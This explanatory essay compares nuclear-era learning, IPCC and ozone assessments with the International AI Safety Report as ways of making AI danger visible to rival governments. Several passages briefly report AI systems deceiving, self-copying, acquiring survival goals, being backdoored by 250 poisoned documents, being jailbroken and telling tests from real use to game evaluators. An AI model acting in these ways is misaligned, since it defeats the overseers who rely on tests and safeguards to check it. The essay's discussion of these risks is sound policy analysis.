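# Making AI danger visible to rival governments: scientific assessments, scientist dialogues and capability demonstrations

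## What would make AI danger as plain to rival governments as nuclear danger was?

Rival governments need some shared idea of a technology's danger to agree on limiting it. The United States and the Soviet Union could draw theirs from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a long series of weapons tests. The United States and China, today's leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have no comparable record for the harms that worry many AI researchers most, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. Some experts expect a catastrophe of this kind unless governments act, while others think the chance is remote. A number of scientists, companies and public bodies are trying to make the danger visible to governments before a disaster happens.

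People trying to make AI danger visible to rival governments focus on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and research. They worry most about frontier models, which are the most capable at the time. Some of these people write scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, in which appointed experts state what the evidence on a question shows and how sure they are. Others hold Track 2 dialogues, where people without government office, often scientists, meet counterparts from a rival country, hoping to inform both governments. Others stage capability demonstrations, which show an audience that an AI system can do something dangerous in order to change what the audience believes. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project proposed a demonstration of the bomb in the Franck Report of June 1945, before any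 attack on a city.

### Legibility and common knowledge

All of these people are trying to make a danger more legible. A danger is legible to the extent that people with different interests can see it, trace it to the same cause and judge its size. A house fire is highly legible, even to neighbours who dislike each other. Dead fish in a river are less legible, because the anglers blame the factory upstream, its owner blames a hot summer, and nobody is sure how many fish there were to begin with.

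Two wary parties can both see a danger and still fail to act on it because each is unsure what the other knows. Suppose that Anna and Ben share a garden wall, and each has separately noticed that it is leaning. They can afford to repair it only if both pay. Anna would gladly pay half if she expected Ben to do the same, but as far as she knows, he has never looked at the wall. Ben thinks the same about her. One evening Anna sees him from an upstairs window, holding a spirit level against the bricks. Now she knows that he knows. But Ben did not see her watching, so he still expects her to refuse, and she can work out that he does. The next day a surveyor tells them both, together, that the wall will fall. The danger is now common knowledge, which means that each knows of it, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Either of them can now suggest splitting the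 bill without first having to prove that there is a problem.

Governments can get stuck in the same way. If Washington and Beijing each privately fear some kind of AI system, but neither is sure that the other does, each may take the other's call for limits as a trick to slow a competitor. Common knowledge removes that obstacle but not others. Ben, for example, may still hope that Anna will pay for the whole wall.

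### What the bombs left behind

Nuclear weapons left damage that people could walk through and measure. *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, the official American study of the air war, estimated that the bombs killed 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and destroyed six square miles, over half of the two cities' built-up land. The Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the bomb, covered blast pressure, flash burns, radiation injuries and shielding in separate sections of *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. American investigators used school records to help plot mortality against distance. The historian Alex Wellerstein mentions one Hiroshima school about a kilometre from the centre of the explosion, in a zone where about 98 percent of schoolchildren died.

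The number of people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki remains uncertain. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that most authors use one of two figures for the combined toll. The low figure, about 110,000, comes from American government work in the 1940s and depends heavily on guesses about how many people were in the cities at the time. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's count, told Congress that he could offer only a guess. The high figure, about 210,000, comes from Japanese and international scientists who recounted in the 1970s and added people missing from the earlier statistics, including Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees the low figure more often in sources that stress the need for the bombings, and the high one in sources that stress the victims' suffering. Despite this disagreement by a factor of about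 two, nobody doubted that one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, showed that radioactive fallout was a different danger, one that could harm people far from any target. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion, on an islet in a coral reef, vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). Debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site. The US authorities evacuated more than 230 people from nearby atolls, but took two days to reach the islanders of Rongelap and Utirik.

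Much of what the public learned from Bravo came out by accident and against the wishes of the American government, which held the evidence. On 14 March a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, came into port with 23 contaminated men aboard. It had been working 14 miles outside the danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep out spies, not to protect health. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, held a press conference that the National Security Archive calls generally misleading, but he admitted there that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". One of the fishermen died in September. Protests spread around the world, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. An American model of 1954 laid Bravo's fallout over the northeastern United States so that officials could judge its extent on familiar ground.

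### What the superpowers learned, and what they did not

The political scientist Joseph Nye studied nuclear learning, the process by which American and Soviet leaders changed their beliefs and policies on nuclear weapons through experience and shared information. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Nye argued that learning helped explain the rivalry, which scholars at the time generally explained by power alone. He wrote that learning had gone further in some areas than in others, and named five: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the forces needed for deterrence.

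*Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) retells the history, in which the two sides came to similar beliefs separately, long before they cooperated. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, as a ploy to keep the American monopoly. Each side then learned about the danger by itself, mostly from weapons tests and modelling, and above all after the hydrogen bomb arrived. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet leader and heard the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use such weapons. Winston Churchill thought in 1955 that the atomic bomb had still been within human control, but that with the hydrogen bomb "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionized". Thirty years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev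 declared together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

| Area | What both sides came to believe, in Nye's account | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | These weapons were destructive beyond any precedent | No direct fighting between the two; the joint declaration of 1985 |
| Control | Accidents, false alarms and escalation were real dangers | The hotline; talks on accidents and on incidents at sea in the early 1970s |
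| Spread | Exported nuclear technology would not reliably stay peaceful | Cooperation from the mid-1960s; the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Arms race | The race was volatile, costly and risky | Bilateral arms control agreements, but only in the 1970s |

Nye's 2011 list of convergences does not include the structure of deterrent forces. He also calls the shared view of the arms race "common knowledge", but he means only that both sides had come to hold it.

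Officials within each government also drew different lessons about nuclear weapons. A note in the 1987 article contrasts two Soviet officers. General Talenskii wrote in 1965 that there was no more dangerous illusion than the idea of thermonuclear war as a tool of politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would bring "moral disarmament". On the American side, Nye reports that Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of the nuclear bombers, told a government adviser in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, whatever national policy was. Nye thinks crises, especially the Cuban missile crisis, played a large part in nuclear learning. He concludes that this learning was "slow, halting, and incomplete" overall, even though governments had Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of test explosions to learn from.

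### How AI differs

People who warn about advanced AI have much less to point to than those who warned about nuclear weapons. As of December 2026, no AI system has escaped human control for good, and there is no public case of anyone using one to build a weapon of mass destruction. The warnings rest on tests, smaller incidents and arguments about where the technology is heading, and an official can accept every test result and still reject the forecast. When harm does come, its origin may be unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an intrusion into a computer network, as Nye notes, can go unseen for a long time and is hard to trace afterwards. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, investigators may well argue over whether to blame the model, the criminal or the hospital's old software.

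The same AI ability is also both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them. Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and the American programme to promote them abroad helped India obtain material for its 1974 nuclear explosion, but a reactor and a bomb are different objects. A government sees a frontier model as an economic opportunity, a military asset and a hazard all in one, and may attend mainly to the opportunity. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes US Vice-President JD Vance as saying, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

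Governments built the first nuclear weapons, ran the tests and kept the results, but private companies build frontier AI models, run many of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities, and largely decide what to publish. Nye observed that firms have a financial reason to hide computer break-ins, because disclosure hurts confidence and share prices. AI companies have the same reason to hide alarming results, but they also have a reason to publicize them, since a frightening result can advertise a powerful product. Either motive gives a rival government grounds to discount what the companies report.

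Finally, experts disagree about what might cause an AI disaster and how likely one is. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by officials and leading scientists. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate that autonomous systems might be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Senate that a system might acquire a goal that includes its own survival, and Fang Binxing, a Chinese security specialist, has voiced much the same fear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thinks the main obstacle to coexistence with AI lies in human beings. As for the odds, four US senators who drew up a plan for AI policy in 2024 could only ask the relevant committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, and assess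 how likely and how dangerous it was.

Like AI danger, nuclear danger was disputed. Officials argued over fallout for years. After the Bravo test, the American authorities blamed a shift in the wind and told the Marshall Islanders that there was no medical reason to expect lasting harm. An American health officer who went to Tokyo used estimates of 70 roentgens for the fishermen's exposure, but thought the true dose might be twice or a hundred times as high. Later research put it at 290 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive, while the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9.

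People also disagreed about whether a nuclear war could be won. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, from 1980, described Soviet military manuals that stressed winning such a war and a Soviet military that had never accepted the Western premise that one was unthinkable. Nobody had the experience to settle the question. *The Effects of Nuclear War* warns that estimates for thousands of detonations were suspect because they came from data on single bursts. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the early 1960s, told a general during an argument over war plans that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The effect of one bomb on one city was beyond dispute, but predictions about a whole war relied on models and guesswork, as predictions about the gravest AI dangers do now. Governments still have much less evidence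 to go on with AI, because it has no undisputed example comparable to the destruction of a city.

### Four tests

The nuclear record suggests four questions to put to any attempt to make AI danger visible:

1. Do both sides believe that the danger is real?
2. Do they trace it to the same cause?
3. Does each know that the other believes it?
4. Does the belief change what they do?

There is some evidence that American and Chinese institutions both take AI risks seriously. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. But they gathered the documents in April 2024, and an important American one, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Much of the overlap concerns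 everyday problems such as unreliable systems and poor transparency. On extreme risks, Wasil and Durgin cite a Chinese technical standard that warns companies about models able to deceive people or copy themselves. But they searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot show how common the view is in Washington or Beijing.

Governments can agree on a term and still disagree about what causes danger. The preamble of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, presents "strategic stability" as an interest of both countries. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues, against the usual reading, that the two governments held competing visions of stability and that each used its own to advance its arms control agenda. The term "AI safety" could hide a similar disagreement. The Chinese standard that warns of self-copying models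 also lists text that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks of AI. An American official who signs a statement on safety with a Chinese counterpart may have a different list of risks in mind.

Whether each side knows what the other thinks is harder to observe. During the Cold War, both armies held nuclear exercises partly to send a message, and each watched the other's closely. According to a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, they still misread each other's capabilities and intentions. Public joint statements are a more direct way for governments to communicate their views. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledges that frontier AI could bring substantial risks through misuse or loss of control. But signing is easy, and each government may wonder how much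 the other meant by it. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China did not join the governments' joint statement.

Conduct is the hardest of the four to change. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a history of nuclear risk in the Cold War, argues that American and Soviet leaders many times knew their actions could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and went ahead for political ends. Distrust can also outweigh fear of a weapon. Two months after Bravo, with protests under way in many countries, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to testing. They reasoned that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. The treaty that ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere came in 1963, nine years after Bravo and two years after the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb.

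## How did ozone and climate assessments turn disputed science into agreed findings?

Radioactive fallout was one of the first dangers that rival governments asked scientists to assess together. In December 1955, the year after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation, with American and Soviet scientists among its members. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) treats the committee as the template for later bodies because it weighs the evidence and leaves safety standards to others. Scientists later did similar work on the ozone layer and the climate. In both cases, experts who had disagreed reached common findings that most governments accepted, but governments then removed most of the cause only in the ozone case.

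### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, reviews published research and reports what it shows, but does no research of its own. Its members are governments, of which there were 195 in 2025, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). The governments meet twice a year and elect about 40 experts to lead the work. Each assessment cycle produces three main reports, on the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis.

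Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline of chapter headings. Governments then settle the scope, schedule and budget, and decide whether to go ahead, and this is where the bargaining starts. Kari De Pryck, a social scientist who observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some delegates have opposed even the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

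Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the elected experts choose among them. The experts must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, a balance of men and women, and normally at least two authors from developing countries in each team.

The authors write a first draft, and any interested expert may sign up to criticise it. A second draft goes to experts and governments, and governments then comment once more on the summary. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors and who check that the authors deal with the objections. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment, which came out between 2021 and 2023. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies with the final report. A government that distrusts a finding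 can therefore look up what critics said about it and how the authors replied.

Experts who agree that something is "probable" may have quite different odds in mind. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave authors two scales to prevent this. One expresses confidence, from very low to very high, which rises with the quality of the evidence and the extent of agreement among experts. The other attaches a probability to each term:

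| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

People who cannot agree on a number can often agree on a range, and the IPCC's fixed terms for likelihood make it easy to follow a judgement over time. In 1990 the IPCC did not expect observations to show human-made warming unequivocally for at least a decade. In 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it called it "extremely likely", or at least 95 percent probable, that human activity was the main cause of warming since the middle of the 20th century. By 2021 it considered human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

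Government approval is the last step. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them, but everyone present must agree to each line of the Summary for Policymakers, the part most officials are likely to read. De Pryck describes the approval sessions, which usually last a week. Delegates ask for changes to a sentence, and the authors judge whether the chapters support those changes. If a few delegates remain unhappy, they gather with the authors at the back of the hall. If many do, they move to another room, where one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country lead the talks. The sentence passes once nobody else asks to speak. If delegates still disagree, they record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the passage.

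The authors have some power, because disowning the text would embarrass everybody. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two camps agreed on a wording the next day.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments find it awkward to disown a finding they have approved, because each delegation accepts every sentence in front of all the others. This produces something close to common knowledge, in the previous section's terms, because each government knows that the others accepted the text and that they saw it do the same. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report.

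A government can still back away from findings it has approved. The United States approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

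Governments also change the summary's content, though less crudely than critics sometimes suppose. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions and found that the text grew by 17 to 53 percent. They also sorted all 886 changes to one summary by purpose. The summary's drafters had made two-thirds of these changes before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Christopher Field, a member of the research team, had helped to lead the working group behind that summary, so the sorting was partly a judgement on his own work and is easier to dispute than the word counts.

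The same comparison showed cuts to the most politically contested material. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. *Changing climate change* reports that in 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to passages on cumulative emissions, which imply a "carbon budget", a limit on the total carbon dioxide humanity can emit for a given level of warming. The authors had expected objections and had prepared support for each sentence. The passage survived, and Mach and colleagues found that it grew from 145 words to 275. In these two cases, at least, governments accepted a limit for the world as a whole but removed figures that showed which groups of countries had emitted the most.

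The procedure is also slow. A cycle takes five to seven years, as Al Khourdajie (2025) notes in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, and the literature grows faster than authors can read it. The IPCC's first assessment cited about 60 percent of the climate studies in a large index, but its sixth cited about 15 percent.

Governments can slow the process further. At an October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time running to agree on dates for the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three reports finished in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those pushing hardest for later dates. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives their argument that the faster schedule would leave authors less than three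 years, because the IPCC chose them only in August 2025. In early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on dates until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### Do assessments understate the danger?

A text that everyone must accept is likely to be cautious. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* calls the IPCC's assessments "inevitably conservative", partly because large groups avoid public disagreement by leaving out high-end estimates, and partly because a scientist's reputation suffers less from a forecast that proves too low than from one that proves too high. Governments also lobby. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes press accounts that delegates from countries that produce fossil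 fuels and meat weakened or removed passages in the 2023 synthesis about the harm these products do.

Sea level has risen faster than the IPCC projected. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2007 that it had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with a central projection of under 2, while temperature had stayed within the projected range. The IPCC's report that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The report mentioned the omission, but many readers probably saw only the numbers. In a wider review in 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found that climate scientists had underestimated change more often than they had overestimated it, which the reviewers attributed to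 a professional habit of restraint.

Assessments can also overstate danger. The 2007 assessment included a badly wrong claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* counts this among the embarrassments that led the IPCC to tighten its procedures. But the claim was deep in a regional chapter, while the sea-level range was in the summary that governments had approved. Caution helps win over reluctant governments, which cannot easily dismiss a text as alarmist when they have edited it themselves. But it may also lead readers to misjudge the size of a danger, even if they correctly understand the danger and its cause.

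### The ozone case

In June 1974, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light there would break CFCs apart and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

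The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while the European Community, which also had large producers, did much less. The science did not settle which approach was right, because estimates of ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone. It raised this to 16.5 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Officials who wanted to wait could point out that the estimated danger was shrinking.

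Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising to cooperate on research but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Antarctic station was falling each October to about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a drop. Some scientists suspected CFCs, but others thought air currents or the solar cycle might explain the loss.

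In 1986, about 150 scientists produced an international assessment backed by NASA, two UN agencies and several other bodies. It gave negotiators one account of the science in place of rival national ones. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still disputed. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole from southern Chile announced that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. In March 1988, an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Within days, DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in developed countries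 by 2000.

Governments agreed to the first cuts before anyone had explained the ozone hole, and turned them into a ban afterwards. Scholars disagree about why. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas credited an epistemic community. This is a network of experts, often in several countries, who advise governments and share beliefs about causes and standards of evidence. In his account, atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials gained influence in American agencies and at the UN Environment Programme, which led the United States to press for strict controls. European governments, where the network was weaker, sided with their chemical firms for longer.

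Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, gave more weight to bargaining in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy*. The Americans first proposed an eventual cut of up to 95 percent, the Europeans preferred something near a freeze, and they agreed to cut by half. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Benedick insisted that the negotiators worked from models of global ozone loss and left the Antarctic hole aside because its cause was unknown. Karen Litfin, another political scientist, doubts that they could have ignored it. She thinks the hole helped the side that wanted to act early, even though it had no official place in the talks.

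Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) argues that Haas's network is too simple an explanation, because many of the same scientists had held much the same views for a decade without result. Parson thought the 1986 assessment mattered because it narrowed what a government could plausibly deny. He also found that firms had largely given up their search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. DuPont acknowledged in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. After Montreal, engineers from the firms that made and used CFCs worked together on the treaty's technical panels. They found replacements faster than almost anyone had expected, which made each tighter limit easier to accept.

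In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the outcome to national self-interest. American officials had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States would have gained more than a trillion dollars even if it had acted alone.

Sunstein's figures offer a convincing motive, but nobody could have estimated the number of cancers without an accepted scientific estimate of how much ozone the world stood to lose. Expert agreement seems to have made the benefits visible, while cheap substitutes kept the costs low. The ozone hole's influence before September 1987 remains uncertain, but the explanation of its cause clearly helped turn a 50 percent cut into a ban.

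The Montreal Protocol also requires its members to review their limits against new scientific assessments at least every four years. Governments do not edit these assessments line by line. They may have been able to leave the summary to the scientists because they had already committed themselves to controls.

### Why agreement on climate did less

Hughes and colleagues recount that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a shared account of the science, which they used to negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention. Since 1990, scientific consensus has grown much firmer, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent.

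The costs of acting on climate fell very differently from those of protecting the ozone layer. CFCs were a small group of products from a few dozen companies, while fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Sunstein compared the Montreal agreement with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required developed countries to cut their emissions. By one estimate he used, Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Such figures depend heavily on how an economist values harm to later generations and to other countries. Even so, they are consistent with the Senate's 95 to 0 vote in 1997 against any treaty that spared developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the US economy.

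Government approval of a finding also doesn't ensure that politicians know it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked 100 British members of parliament by what year emissions had to peak to keep warming to 1.5°C. Newspapers had widely reported the answer, 2025, the year before. Just under 15 percent chose the right year out of six options, about what guessing would produce. The survey excluded ministers, and because it tested a single fact, many members may have understood the problem well enough without remembering the date.

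### An IPCC for AI?

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a body like the IPCC to advise on AI. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running another AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). The panel would regularly report on what AI models can do, what risks they pose and what is likely next, without doing research or recommending policy.

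Critics of the idea can argue that such assessments are too slow for AI. Work on an AI report that took five years to write and came out today would have begun before the release of ChatGPT. Velasco and colleagues accept the point and call for much faster reporting, and the scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 is to report every year. But faster reporting gives reviewers and governments less time to read and object, and their objections are part of what makes an IPCC text hard to attack.

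Thin evidence is a harder problem for AI assessments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways the plant can fail and assigning each a probability. Nobody can write a complete list of failures for a general-purpose AI system, because it works in open-ended settings.

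Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford AI researcher, answers in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that experts need not agree on everything. They can state their uncertainty on a fixed scale, as IPCC authors do, and set out the rival views. The ozone history partly supports this reply, since the academy's estimates changed by a factor of four or more between 1979 and 1984 and the assessments still proved useful. But the ozone researchers were arguing about numbers in the same chemical equations. AI researchers have no comparable theory for estimating the chance of a disaster from a test result, so an honest panel might have to put "low confidence" beside the risks that worry people most. The headline figures may also omit a danger that experts cannot yet quantify, as happened with the sea-level range.

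AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves. Suleyman and Schmidt argue that a trusted panel would give firms somewhere to report and create an expectation that they do so, even before any law required it. Where firms refused, the panel would compile whatever was public. CFC makers solved a milder version of this problem by sending their production figures to an independent accountant, who published only the totals. That worked for tonnes of gas, which are easy to add up, but a finding that one company's model can help design a pathogen loses most of its meaning in a total and may be dangerous to publish in full. Bommasani proposes that scientists seek consensus through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which depends heavily on industry money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference already applies to paper reviewers could manage the resulting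 conflicts.

To limit political pressure, Suleyman and Schmidt would put computer scientists in charge and exclude diplomats and political appointees. This departs from their model, the IPCC, whose member governments choose the topics, nominate authors and approve the summary. Hughes and colleagues conclude from the IPCC's experience that those who must act on an assessment need to help make it, and that they bring their politics with them. A panel without diplomats could work faster and write more bluntly, but the US and Chinese governments could reject conclusions they disliked without going back on an earlier approval.

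## How do the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel reach shared findings?

Two international groups of scientists now assess AI for governments, and both borrow from the IPCC. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023 and covers the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first report in July 2026 and covers a wider field, including AI's benefits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who warned the US Senate about systems that might acquire a goal of survival, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. In both groups, the scientists settle the wording among themselves, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

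### Who writes the Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain also provides the secretariat and has agreed with the other countries to continue until they find the Report a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

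The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, which set the rules for the first edition, gives the chair the power to make final decisions, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for the second edition. A team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations, and take up their comments "where appropriate". The IPCC requires written replies to comments, so a government that distrusts a finding has less to check in the AI report than in an IPCC report.

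More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who gave technical feedback but approved nothing. According to the membership list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, they are also to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

The senior advisers disagree widely about the danger. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is sceptical of such forecasts. Two other advisers are from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed the second edition. These firms have an interest in how the Report describes their products, but they also know things about those products that nobody else does. The writers can use what the firms know and still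 reject their suggestions, although outsiders have to trust the writers to do this well.

A yearly report is slow compared with AI progress, so the team published two shorter Key Updates between the first and second editions. The first covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and new evidence on biological and cyber risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. The update lists three outside researchers who gave comments, while the full edition that followed lists dozens of organisations and individuals, so the team seems to have gained speed partly by getting less review.

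The second edition also covers less ground than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and covers only what it calls emerging risks, which arise from the most advanced models and for which there is the least evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

AI models can gain new abilities within months, but researchers need much longer to find out how those abilities affect society. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

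Several AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when pre-release tests neither established nor ruled out that their new models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. This meant accepting some expense and inconvenience for a danger that might not have existed, but if they had waited for proof, it might have come from an attack.

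Because the dilemma leaves open whether acting too early or waiting is the worse mistake, officials can quote its warnings either to oppose regulation or to support it. Negotiators on the ozone layer had a similar choice in 1987, but they knew which chemicals to cut.

In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions one partial solution, the "if-then" commitment. A developer promises to take a certain precaution if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. But the International AI Safety Report says models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting flaws in how evaluators score them, so a test may miss the ability and fail to trigger the precaution.

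### How the writers handled loss of control

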